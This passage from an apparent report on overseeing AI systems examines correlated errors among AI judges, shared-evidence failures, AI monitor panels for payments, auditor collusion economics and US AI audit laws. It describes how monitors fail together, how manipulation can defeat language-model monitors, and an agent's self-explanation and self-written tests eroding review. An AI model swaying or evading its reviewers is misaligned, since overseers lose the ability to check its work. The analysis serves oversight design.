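The programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and there was only one task. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. Some of its advocates attacked the experiment anyway, and the two published a reply. The experiment matters for governance because the programmers had no way or reason to collude and couldn't copy one another's mistakes, but they still made the same ones.

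### Language models as reviewers

A designer who wants several AI reviewers might buy them from different companies, hoping that different training produces different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards, taking the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from one run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

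Each Helm question has three wrong options, so if two models both answered wrong by guessing at random, they would choose the same option a third of the time. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models matched more often if they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

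This measure can't be used directly in the formula for effective votes. An approval decision has only two possible verdicts, so two reviewers who are both wrong always agree, and the relevant quantity is how often they are wrong about the same case. The result is still good evidence that the errors have shared causes, because unrelated errors would be spread across the wrong options.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, in which correlation can cause wrongful refusals. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of the applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, but applying to 20 firms helped an unlucky applicant much less than expected.

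Studies of this kind depend on a correct answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, a 2024 comparison of 37 models, found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that every model got wrong. All 37 models chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. These results were partly due to flaws in the test itself. Researchers should check the official answer when every model disagrees with it, or they will overstate the correlation between the models' errors.

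*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's verdict depends on its resemblance to the model it is judging. Raw agreement overstates resemblance, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions just by both being usually right. The paper's measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so it is 0 for independent models and positive for models that make the same mistakes more often than chance predicts.

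Nine models judged 39 others, marking their free-text answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, every judge still showed a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

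A panel therefore has to consider how closely its reviewers resemble the agent, as well as one another. If the hospitals' AI reviewer resembles the agent that wrote the repair, it is likely to miss what the agent missed, even if it isn't trying to help the agent. (AI reviewers that side with other AI systems are a different problem.) Goel and colleagues point out that they have shown only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also making it worse.

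They also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when the models come from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. A panel of more capable models may still make fewer mistakes overall because each member makes fewer, but the second and third opinions add less to the first.

### Nine judges

Kohli's experiment comes closest to measuring an approval panel. Nine models from seven families decided, for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the most common human label counted as correct. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the pairs.

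The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. If the models had erred independently, with the same individual error rates, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

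Unanimity was also weaker evidence that an answer was correct than it seemed. The nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases.

Using models from different companies hardly helped. The correlation between two models was only about 0.05 higher when they came from the same family, and the most highly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. The first five of the nine judges supplied 1.96 of the 2.18 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

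Disagreement among people about such sentences could inflate the correlation, since some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that lost the human vote. But Kohli found much the same on RewardBench, a test with definite right answers in which the judge picks the better of two responses. The panel was right 92.7% of the time there, but the correlation was 0.440 and the nine judges had 1.99 effective votes, so an accurate panel can be as redundant as an inaccurate one.

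People seem to do better than the models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of task, but this estimate is less reliable than the figures for the models because it treats the annotators as interchangeable draws from the pool of human labels.

None of these tasks involves deciding whether an AI agent is safe to restart, and newer models have replaced the nine that Kohli tested, so a hospital group shouldn't use 0.44 in its own calculations. But there is now enough evidence against r = 0 that a designer who assumes it should have to justify doing so.

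### Weighting the votes

If some votes repeat others, a better way of counting might help. Suppose two reviewers who are each right 70% of the time approve a repair, and a third who is right 80% of the time refuses it. Suppose also that, before the review, the repair was as likely to be sound as not. If all three reviewers are independent, there is a 58% chance that the repair is sound, which favours approval. But if the first two are copies of one model, their approvals count as one piece of evidence, and the chance falls to 37%, which favours refusal.

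Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) develop this idea in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. Standard methods estimate each judge's reliability and then treat the judges as independent given the true answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues add a term for how strongly each pair of judges' votes move together. (The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes neighbouring magnets that tend to line up.) They prove that ignoring these ties can reverse the correct verdict even when each judge's reliability is estimated exactly. If the judges share a hidden influence, adding more judges doesn't eliminate the loss from ignoring it. On three real datasets, their method did better than the standard ones.

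Kohli is more pessimistic about weighting. He tried a method that infers each judge's reliability from the votes, and another that weights judges by their known accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and that of independent judges. Weights based on the correlations closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on another dataset.

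These results are compatible. Good weights stop a panel from counting one opinion twice, as in the example with the copies, but they can't add an observation that no reviewer made. When all nine judges are wrong, every weighting gives the wrong answer. Estimated weights are also hard to defend on a panel with legal duties, because the auditor would want to know why her vote counts 0.4 times as much as someone else's and whether next year's software update will change that.

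### When everyone reads the same thing

Honest governors can make the same mistake because they share training or because they rely on the same information. The second problem affects people as much as machines, and it enabled one of the largest thefts on record.

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion from a wallet that required approval from at least three signers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the signers all used a web interface from an outside supplier, and that attackers had tampered with it. Each signer approved what looked like a routine internal transfer but was in fact a transaction that handed over control of the wallet.

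Thieves used the governors' keys at Ronin and AFX, but at Bybit the governors used the keys themselves. As far as anyone knows, they were honest, separate people, but they were effectively one reviewer because they all trusted the same screen. The devices that held their keys could in principle have warned them, but Rivas and colleagues show that the real request would have looked much like a normal one on those devices, since most of it isn't in a form that people can read. Automated checks may not have helped either. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point as saying that Bybit's AI-based threat detection struggled with this kind of attack.

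A fourth signer looking at the same screen would have added almost no protection. Rivas and colleagues suggest a separate internal service that checks each transaction against fixed policies, which might have stopped the theft. The service would read the transaction itself rather than what the screen displayed.

Reviewers can depend on one account even when nobody has tampered with anything. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied three hazard-analysis methods from older safety-critical industries to an AI developer whose agents write much of its code. One hazard, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, is that the agent submits its code with its own explanation of what it did and why. The human reviewer is swayed by the explanation, so the review is partly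 the agent's assessment of itself.

The analysis also describes a slower version of the problem. The agent writes tests and documentation as well as code. As these accumulate, reviewers begin to treat them as the standard, and the agent consults them for its next task. If the agent consistently overlooks something, the tests that should catch the omission eventually don't check for it either.

Carlucci and colleagues built their developer from public documents and describe their findings as illustrative. The findings show how a review could lose its independence, but not how often this happens or how much it matters. Still, the hospital panel has the same arrangement if the agent, or the engineer who repaired it, writes one report and sends it to all five governors. As a simple precaution, each governor could inspect the system and record a provisional verdict before opening the report. That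 would reduce the influence of the report's explanation, but it wouldn't help with a fault that leaves no trace in anything the governors inspect.

### The grid

Suppose a designer wants protection against both problems at once, and can choose from three families of models and three independent sources of evidence. She sets up nine monitors, one for each combination, and lets a majority of five decide:

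| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| Family B | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| Family C | C1 | C2 | C3 |

If family A has a blind spot and source 1 is false, monitors A1, A2, A3, B1 and C1 are all wrong. That is five of the nine, so one bad family and one bad source are enough to produce a wrong majority, even though the set of monitors looks very diverse.

A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. Requiring six approvals would stop those five from approving a bad action on their own, but they could still block a good one by wrongly refusing it, since only four monitors would be left to approve it. Giving the monitors different weights doesn't work either. There are nine ways to pair one bad family with one bad source, and each monitor is affected by five of these pairs. Whatever the weights are, the monitors affected by a pair hold five-ninths of the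 total weight on average, so for at least one pair they hold a majority.

A rule based on which monitors approved can still succeed. The nine combinations are the designer's fail-prone sets, and the hospital panel's rule works here too if an action is approved only when no single set contains all the approvers. Approvals from A1, B2 and C3 are enough, because no single combination includes all three. Approvals from A1, A2, A3, B1 and C1 are not enough, because all five monitors belong to family A or source 1. If family A and source 1 fail, the remaining monitors (B2, B3, C2 and C3) still satisfy the rule, so they can approve a good action without help.

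Zanolini, who proposed this grid for AI monitors, then tested whether real monitors fail in this pattern. His monitors checked payments against records such as an invoice or the company's own list of suppliers. Monitors that shared a record made wrongful approvals together, but monitors with different records did not. So he tried a simpler rule that ignores families and approves a payment when the monitors in favour have read at least two different sources between them. On new data, this rule was as safe as the best rule that counts votes, and it blocked about 1% of correct payments, compared with about 7% for the vote-counting rule.

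Zanolini had also set a stricter test in advance, that some rule should be able to withstand every kind of manipulation in the study. No rule could do so for his twelve language-model monitors. Adding an ordinary program that checks payment details against the company's records solved the problem in the cases he measured, because such a program cannot be persuaded. Other manipulations might still defeat it.

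These results, like Kohli's, suggest that three brands of model provide less diversity than their names imply. Zanolini adds that different evidence can provide some of the missing diversity. His conclusion applies most clearly to decisions that can be checked against independent records, such as payments. It is less obvious what those records would be for a repaired hospital agent. The designer might give the AI reviewer the agent's logs, the auditor the hospitals' own server records, and the regulator's officer the results of an attempt to reproduce the fault.

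If the evidence is separated, a governor who sees one record instead of three will probably make more mistakes. The three reviewers from the earlier example show how many more a panel can tolerate. With the shared cause, each misjudged about 5% of bad actions, and a majority let 1.5% through. Fully independent reviewers would do equally well under majority rule if each misjudged about 7%. Under a unanimity rule, each could misjudge about 21% and they would still match the panel with the shared cause.

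### Measuring the correlation

The hospitals could try to measure r by giving their governors repairs with known faults, but good governors rarely make mistakes, so there would be few shared mistakes to count. Suppose an auditor plants 200 faults, which is already a lot of work. Two governors with a 5% error rate would be wrong together about 0.5 times on average if their errors were independent, and about 2.3 times if a fifth of their errors had a shared cause. Even in the second case, there is a one-in-three chance of seeing at most one shared mistake, which wouldn't look suspicious.

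Testing is impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low, as Butler and Finelli argued at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They held that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at the very low rates life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak to make it an axiom. If three governors are each wrong once in a hundred cases, independence implies that all three are wrong together once in a million. Checking that figure directly would take several million trials. If a single document misled all three once in a thousand cases, the true rate would be a thousand times higher. The designer is more likely to find such a document by listing what each governor reads than by counting their votes.

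## Governors who can gain by colluding

A list of what each governor reads can expose a document that would mislead all of them. It doesn't help against an auditor who read the right document, saw that the fault was still there, and kept quiet because the developer rewarded her for it. Economists who study such cases assume that a governor is honest only while honesty pays, and then work out when it does, rather than sorting people into honest and dishonest. This replaces a guess about character with a comparison between sums of money, some of which a designer can change.

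### The price of a false approval

Suppose the developer secretly offers the hospital panel's auditor 30 to approve a faulty repair. If she is caught, she keeps the 30 but pays a penalty of 200. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty costs her 20 on average, so she gains 10 by approving. With a 20% chance, it costs her 40 on average, so she loses 10. She breaks even at 15%.

Doubling the inspections solves the problem only if the developer's offer stays at 30. If the restart is worth 100 to the developer, it can offer 45, and the auditor again gains by colluding. To be safe, the hospitals need an expected penalty as large as the most the developer would pay. With a stake of 100, they would have to raise either the chance of detection to 50% or the penalty to 500. The auditor also can't pay more than she owns. If her firm is worth 120, a nominal penalty of 200 is effectively 120, and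 at a 20% chance of detection it deters only offers below 24.

The developer may not need to offer a hidden payment. If it renews her contract every year, the renewal brings her a profit of 50, and she expects to lose it after an unfavourable report, then approving is already worth 50 to her, more than the expected penalty of 40. With the hidden payment added, approving is worth 80, and it would take a 40% chance of detection to deter her. An investigator who looked only for secret payments would miss the renewal, which is the larger incentive.

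### A supervisor who can hide evidence

The economist Jean Tirole published a model of this bargain in 1986. The working-paper version, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), describes a principal who owns a business, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. In the hospital case, the hospitals are the principal, the developer is the agent and the auditor is the supervisor.

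The agent's output depends on its effort and on how favourable conditions are. The agent knows the conditions, but the principal sees only the output. When conditions are good, the agent can therefore work less and blame the lower output on bad conditions. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the true conditions and sometimes learns nothing. She can hide proof but can't forge it. When she has proof that conditions are good, the agent gains if she reports that she found nothing, and will pay her up to the value of that gain.

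If the pretence is worth 100 to the agent, the principal can promise the supervisor 100 for proof of it, and the agent can't profitably outbid that. A smaller reward may be enough, because a bribe loses value when it has to be hidden. If a bribe that costs the agent 100 is worth only 60 to the supervisor, a reward of 60 is enough. The principal can also make the pretence less valuable by offering the agent less generous terms whenever the supervisor reports nothing, though this reduces output.

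Tirole's model illustrates what economists later called the collusion-proofness principle. If a contract would lead the agent to bribe the supervisor, the principal can write another that produces the same result openly. The principal pays the supervisor the amount of the bribe and deducts it from the agent's pay, so the two have nothing left to arrange in secret. The principal therefore need only consider contracts under which nobody wants to collude. Even under the best of these contracts, the principal pays more in rewards or loses output because bribery is possible. Bribery never happens under such a contract, so its absence is poor evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary.

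The hospitals could use Tirole's remedy and pay the auditor for every fault she proves. With a 10% chance of detection, a reward of 10 cancels the offer of 30, but cancelling an offer of 100 would take a reward of 80. The remedy depends heavily on the auditor being unable to forge proof. If she can exaggerate a harmless oddity into a fault, she can collect the reward for doing so or demand money from the developer for not doing so. The hospitals should probably pay only for faults that someone else can reproduce.

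*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) considers an agent who bribes the supervisor not to monitor, as well as the usual case where the bribe is for misreporting what she found. An auditor who accepts the earlier bribe and never opens the logs has no evidence to hide, and she can write her report without knowingly saying anything false. The paper shows that the principal can ignore this kind of bribe if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. That may not be true of AI audits, which take scarce experts a long time and can easily find nothing.

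### Private information and side deals

Partners in a bribe often don't know each other's circumstances. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) added this to the theory of collusion. Economists had usually analysed groups as if each member acted alone, assuming either that nobody could enforce agreements among them or that the principal could prevent such agreements at no cost. In the paper's model, members can talk to one another and make binding side contracts, but each keeps some information private.

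Each colluder then has private information that the other lacks, just as both have information that the principal lacks. Suppose the auditor would accept as little as 45 and the developer would pay as much as 100. Any price in between would suit both, but they may never agree if she asks for 110, hoping that the developer is desperate, and the developer claims that the restart is worth only 40. Their ignorance of each other's limits protects the hospitals, because it can prevent a deal. An auditor who has worked for the same developer for ten years knows roughly what a restart is worth to it, which is a reason to rotate auditors even if nobody suspects the current one.

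Comparing reports can also discourage lying. If two auditors examine the same agent, their honest findings will usually match, so the hospitals could pay each auditor according to how well her report matches the other's. A lone liar would tend to lose money. In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, Laffont and Martimort (2000) studied such schemes when participants can collude, in a setting where people have related private information about a public good. They found that the best scheme that withstands collusion is less efficient than what could be achieved if nobody colluded. Collusion undermines the audit scheme because two auditors who agree on a story can make their reports match perfectly.

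These results assume that the side contract holds, which is a strong assumption about a bribe because no court will make a developer pay for a false approval. The developer can keep its money once it has the approval, and an auditor who expects this won't approve. Colluders get around the problem through friendship, repeated dealings or threats to expose each other. All of these take time to build and can break down, so an obvious aim for a designer is to make side deals hard to enforce. Some recent technology makes them easier to enforce.

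### A bribe that costs nothing

Some blockchain voting schemes pay people for agreeing with the majority. In one proposal, SchellingCoin, participants vote simultaneously on some fact, and everyone on the winning side receives a payment, P. Each votes for the truth because each expects the others to. In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes an attack, which he credits to Andrew Miller, that breaks this scheme. The attacker promises to pay P plus a small extra amount, ε, to everyone who votes for a falsehood, but only if the falsehood loses.

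| Your vote | Your payment if the truth wins | Your payment if the falsehood wins |
|---|---|---|
| For the truth | P | 0 |
| For the falsehood, without a bribe | 0 | P |
| For the falsehood, with the attacker's promise | P + ε | P |

Given this promise, a voter does better by voting for the falsehood, whether they expect the truth or the falsehood to win. If all voters reason this way, the falsehood wins and the attacker owes nothing. Buterin presents this as a challenge to the assumption, which he calls new and untested, that people in such a game will act honestly because they expect others to.

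*The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (DanielVarga, 2015) restates the attack for a theft of 25 bitcoins. The thief promises 25.01 bitcoins to those who help, payable only if the theft fails. Readers of the post disputed whether helping is really the dominant choice, since that would seem to leave only one stable outcome. They were right to question it, because the table ignores the case in which a voter's own vote decides the result. Suppose three people vote for the truth and two for the falsehood. If one of the three switched, the falsehood would win and she would still receive P, so she has no reason to switch. The two on the losing side collect P + ε, so they have no reason to switch either. The attack has then failed and cost the attacker 2(P + ε). But the three gain nothing by continuing to vote for the truth, and any of them who expects another to switch should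 switch first.

The attacker needs enough money to pay if the attack fails, and voters must believe the attacker would pay. A smart contract can meet both conditions because it holds the money publicly and releases it automatically. The contract also needs a record of how each person voted, so a secret ballot that leaves voters no proof of their choice removes most of the threat. Public voting records, which many designs adopt for accountability, increase it. In AgentCity, for example, a briber could promise to replace the deposit of any adjudicator who lost it for siding with the briber, and would pay nothing if enough adjudicators took the briber's side.

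The hospital panel doesn't pay its members for agreeing, but a similar promise could work there. The developer might offer to cover each governor's legal costs and lost income if they vote to approve and get into trouble because the others refused. If three accept, the restart goes ahead and nobody makes a claim. In writing, the promise would look like an ordinary indemnity.

### Coalitions and small bribes

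In *On Collusion*, a 2019 essay later included in his book *Proof of Stake*, Buterin argues more broadly that designers have relied on a kind of game theory in which every player decides alone. Once players can form coalitions, many games have no stable outcome. Suppose three of the five governors split a bribe of 90 equally, taking 30 each. The two left out can offer one of them 40 to switch sides and keep 25 each. The governors left out of that split can break it up in the same way, as can those left out of every later one. This instability does little to protect the hospitals, because each new coalition still approves the faulty repair.

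Large electorates have a different weakness, because each voter is unlikely to decide the outcome. Suppose that 1,000 people vote on a proposal that would cost each of them 50, and that each has a 1% chance of casting the deciding vote. Supporting the proposal costs a voter only 0.5 in expectation, so a bribe of 1 is worth taking. An attacker can therefore buy a majority for 501 and do 50,000 of damage. A governor on a panel of five is much more likely to cast the deciding vote, but this makes bribery more expensive only if the governors share the harm, and in the hospital case the patients bear it.

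Buterin (2020) points out in *Coordination, good and bad* that colluders often act as independent people would, so an observer has to examine their incentives instead of their behaviour. This is one reason to ask who pays an auditor before a report looks suspicious.

### Self-interest in place of honesty

Cryptographers have tried to design protocols that don't assume honesty. In *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (2004), Joseph Halpern and Vanessa Teague considered selfish people who hold shares of a secret key, as in Shamir's scheme. Each wants to learn the secret and, if possible, to be the only one who does.

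Suppose three people each hold one share of a secret, all three shares are needed to recover it, and everyone is supposed to send their share to the others at the same moment. If the other two send their shares and you don't, you learn the secret and they don't. If either of them doesn't send, you can't learn the secret whether or not you send yours. Keeping quiet is therefore never worse for you and sometimes better, so selfish holders all keep quiet and nobody learns the secret. Agreeing to exchange shares over ten rounds doesn't help. Nobody sends in the tenth round, because there is no later round in which to punish a cheat. The ninth round is then the last one that matters, so nobody sends in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

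Halpern and Teague's solution is to keep the holders from knowing which round is the last. In a simplified version by Dov Gordon and Jonathan Katz, from 2006, a dealer gives out new shares in every round. The shares contain the real secret with probability β and a dummy otherwise, and the holders can't tell which until they combine them. If anybody withholds a share, the others stop for good. Suppose each holder values learning the secret alone at 100, learning it together at 60, and never learning it at 0. A cheat gets 100 if the shares are real and 0 otherwise, so cheating is worth 100β on average. Cooperating is worth 60, because the real secret turns up eventually. Selfish holders therefore cooperate if β is below 0.6. With β at 0.25, they need four rounds on average.

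The dealer has to know roughly how much each holder values being the only one to learn the secret, and this simple version considers only one cheater at a time. Later cryptographers designed protocols that withstand coalitions up to a given size, but these still depend on assumptions about what the members want. The protocol gets selfish people to do something they are supposed to do together, so on an approval panel it protects against wrongful refusal. Its more basic limit is that it does not stop three governors from combining their shares to restart a dangerous agent, which is what a briber would pay them to do.

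### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on whether pay changes auditors' honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private firms to audit their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Those in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

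- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements, known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true figure. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but the true share was 59% according to the back-checks. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

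Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new terms than under the old ones during the same period. This strongly supports the economists' view of honesty, since checking these auditors' characters would not have predicted which of their reports were true. The experiment doesn't establish that plants paid bribes, because auditors who hoped to be hired again could have produced the same reports without discussing it with the plants. Because the researchers changed several things together, the main comparison can't show how much each contributed.

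AI auditors face almost the same conflict of interest when a developer picks its auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it, because the auditor then has a reason to be lenient. Central payment and random assignment of auditors could also be used for AI, since neither depends on anything specific to industrial pollution.

Back-checks are harder to apply to AI audits. An inspector can return to a chimney with the same instrument and get a number to compare with the legal limit. Some parts of an AI audit can be rechecked in a similar way. A second auditor could check who had access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or rerun a test of whether the model helps with bioweapons if the developer has kept the same version. But an auditor may also have to judge whether the developer assessed a risk adequately. Two honest experts could disagree about that, so an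 auditor who lies about it can pass the lie off as a difference of opinion.

AI auditing also involves far fewer companies. Duflo and colleagues could see false readings pile up just below the limit because they had hundreds of plants to compare. If six AI developers each have one audit a year, re-examining a fifth of the reports means roughly one re-examination a year, and no statistical pattern would emerge for a long time. Random assignment of auditors would also be easier to prepare for, because a developer can cultivate all the competent firms if there are only three.

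Finally, honest reports reduced pollution because a regulator could punish the plants they exposed. An honest report on an AI developer would need somebody able and willing to act on it.

### Illinois: an audit the developer buys

Among US states with frontier AI laws, Illinois was the first to require outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts the Illinois law with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which do not require annual independent audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and the governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

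The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate sent it to the House, covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each such developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's risk management rules, which include following the developer's own safety framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the payment or its size depend on the results. The auditor must have relevant expertise and describe its procedures for conflicts of interest.

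In the earlier example, the Act would forbid the payment of 30 but still allow the renewal worth 50. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and nothing in the Act prevents it from hiring a different one after an unwelcome report. The Act also does not provide for auditors to be assigned at random or for anyone to repeat part of the audit. A developer that fails to have an audit can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report, though ordinary fraud law might still apply.

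The report goes first to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. Developers may also stop auditors from taking notes, copying documents or removing anything from the premises, with the fair reason that a stolen model could do great harm. But without the first auditor's notes, a second auditor has little to check, which lowers the chance of detection on which the calculation depends.

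The auditor can't block a model's release, so it governs only through how others use its report. It could still mislead a customer or an attorney general who relied on its signature.

### California: a list of approved auditors

California has more say over who may act as an auditor, but doesn't require any developer to hire one. The governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, whose final text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a scheme by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier drafts would have created a separate commission. The agency will write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and must consider conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and conduct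 that casts doubt on an auditor's integrity.

A designated organisation may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the outcome. It must be free of the company's control and report changes in its relevant funding sources every year. But the statute explicitly makes hiring one optional, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. A company has some reason to take part, because a court may treat an audit under the scheme as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

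The second bill creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not audit their own work, and must keep their supporting documents for ten years. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of these rules by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

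Removal is a real penalty for the auditor, something the Illinois Act lacks. How much it deters depends on how many clients the auditor has. If ten clients each bring in 50 a year, removal costs the auditor 500 a year, and a 20% chance of removal is an expected loss of 100, more than the 50 at stake with any one client. With two clients, removal costs 100 and the expected loss is 20, less than the 50 at stake. Auditors that specialise in the largest AI developers could easily have too few clients for removal to deter them.

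The legislature also weakened one rule. A March 2026 version, kept in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2026), barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way. A well-paid job can serve as a delayed bribe, and the final law lets an auditor start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends.

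Industry groups opposed AB 1405 on other grounds. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill was premature because the field has no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, and warned that a registry without them would "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses already rely on. The Chamber's objection is about competence, but it also matters for collusion, because it is very hard to prove that an auditor hid something without a standard for what a correct audit would have found. That seems a good reason to write standards quickly, but a weaker reason to go without a registry in the meantime, since the registry at least gives people somewhere to report misconduct.

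### Evaluators inside the developers

Two further arrangements depend on promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI developers embed evaluators from outside organisations. Anthropic committed to doing so whatever others did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

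An embedded evaluator has a clear advantage over an annual auditor because it can watch decisions as the staff make them, when a concealed test result or a skipped safeguard is much easier to notice. But it also depends on the developer for its access, its desk and probably the goodwill of the people it sees every day. Even if a foundation pays its salary, the developer can hurt it by cutting off access, which an evaluation group needs for its work and its reputation. Because the pledge is voluntary, each developer can choose its evaluators and end the arrangement unless it signs those powers away. Whether developers give up these powers would be a better test of the pledge than how many evaluators they admit.

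On 29 September, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump described it as morally binding. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", presumably to do this among other tasks.

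| Arrangement | Who selects the outside party | Who pays | Who can end the relationship | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant | The plant | The regulator, in principle |
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Not the plant | Independent agencies, on a random sample |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer, by hiring another | No routine re-check; officials see a redacted report |
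| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, from auditors the state lists | The developer | The developer; the state can also remove an auditor from its lists | The state, mainly after a complaint |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, unless it agrees otherwise | A matter for each agreement | The developer, unless it agrees otherwise | No law requires a check |
| White House accord | The company, unless it agrees otherwise | A matter for each agreement | The company, since the accord is unenforceable | An overseer whom the president appoints |

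The two state systems are closer to Gujarat before the reform than to the experiment, because the company under audit still chooses its auditor. They are better than the old system in some ways, since both prohibit tying an auditor's pay to the result, Illinois publishes a version of the report, and California can strike off an auditor. As of October 2026, neither state's compulsory rules have begun to apply to an audit, so it is too early to know how auditors will behave under them.

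Developers can object to admitting an auditor picked by lot, who might be careless with secrets or have ties to a rival. A state could address much of this objection by screening auditors first, as California plans to, and letting a developer reject one candidate for a stated conflict of interest. Payment is easier to arrange, because the Illinois Act already charges each large developer its share of the cost of administering the law. The state could add the auditors' fees to that bill and pay the auditors itself. Federal law might later displace the state's rules, because Illinois lets developers comply through an equivalent federal scheme that includes independent audits. The White House accord would not qualify as it stands, since it doesn't legally require an audit.

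## AI systems as governors of other AI systems

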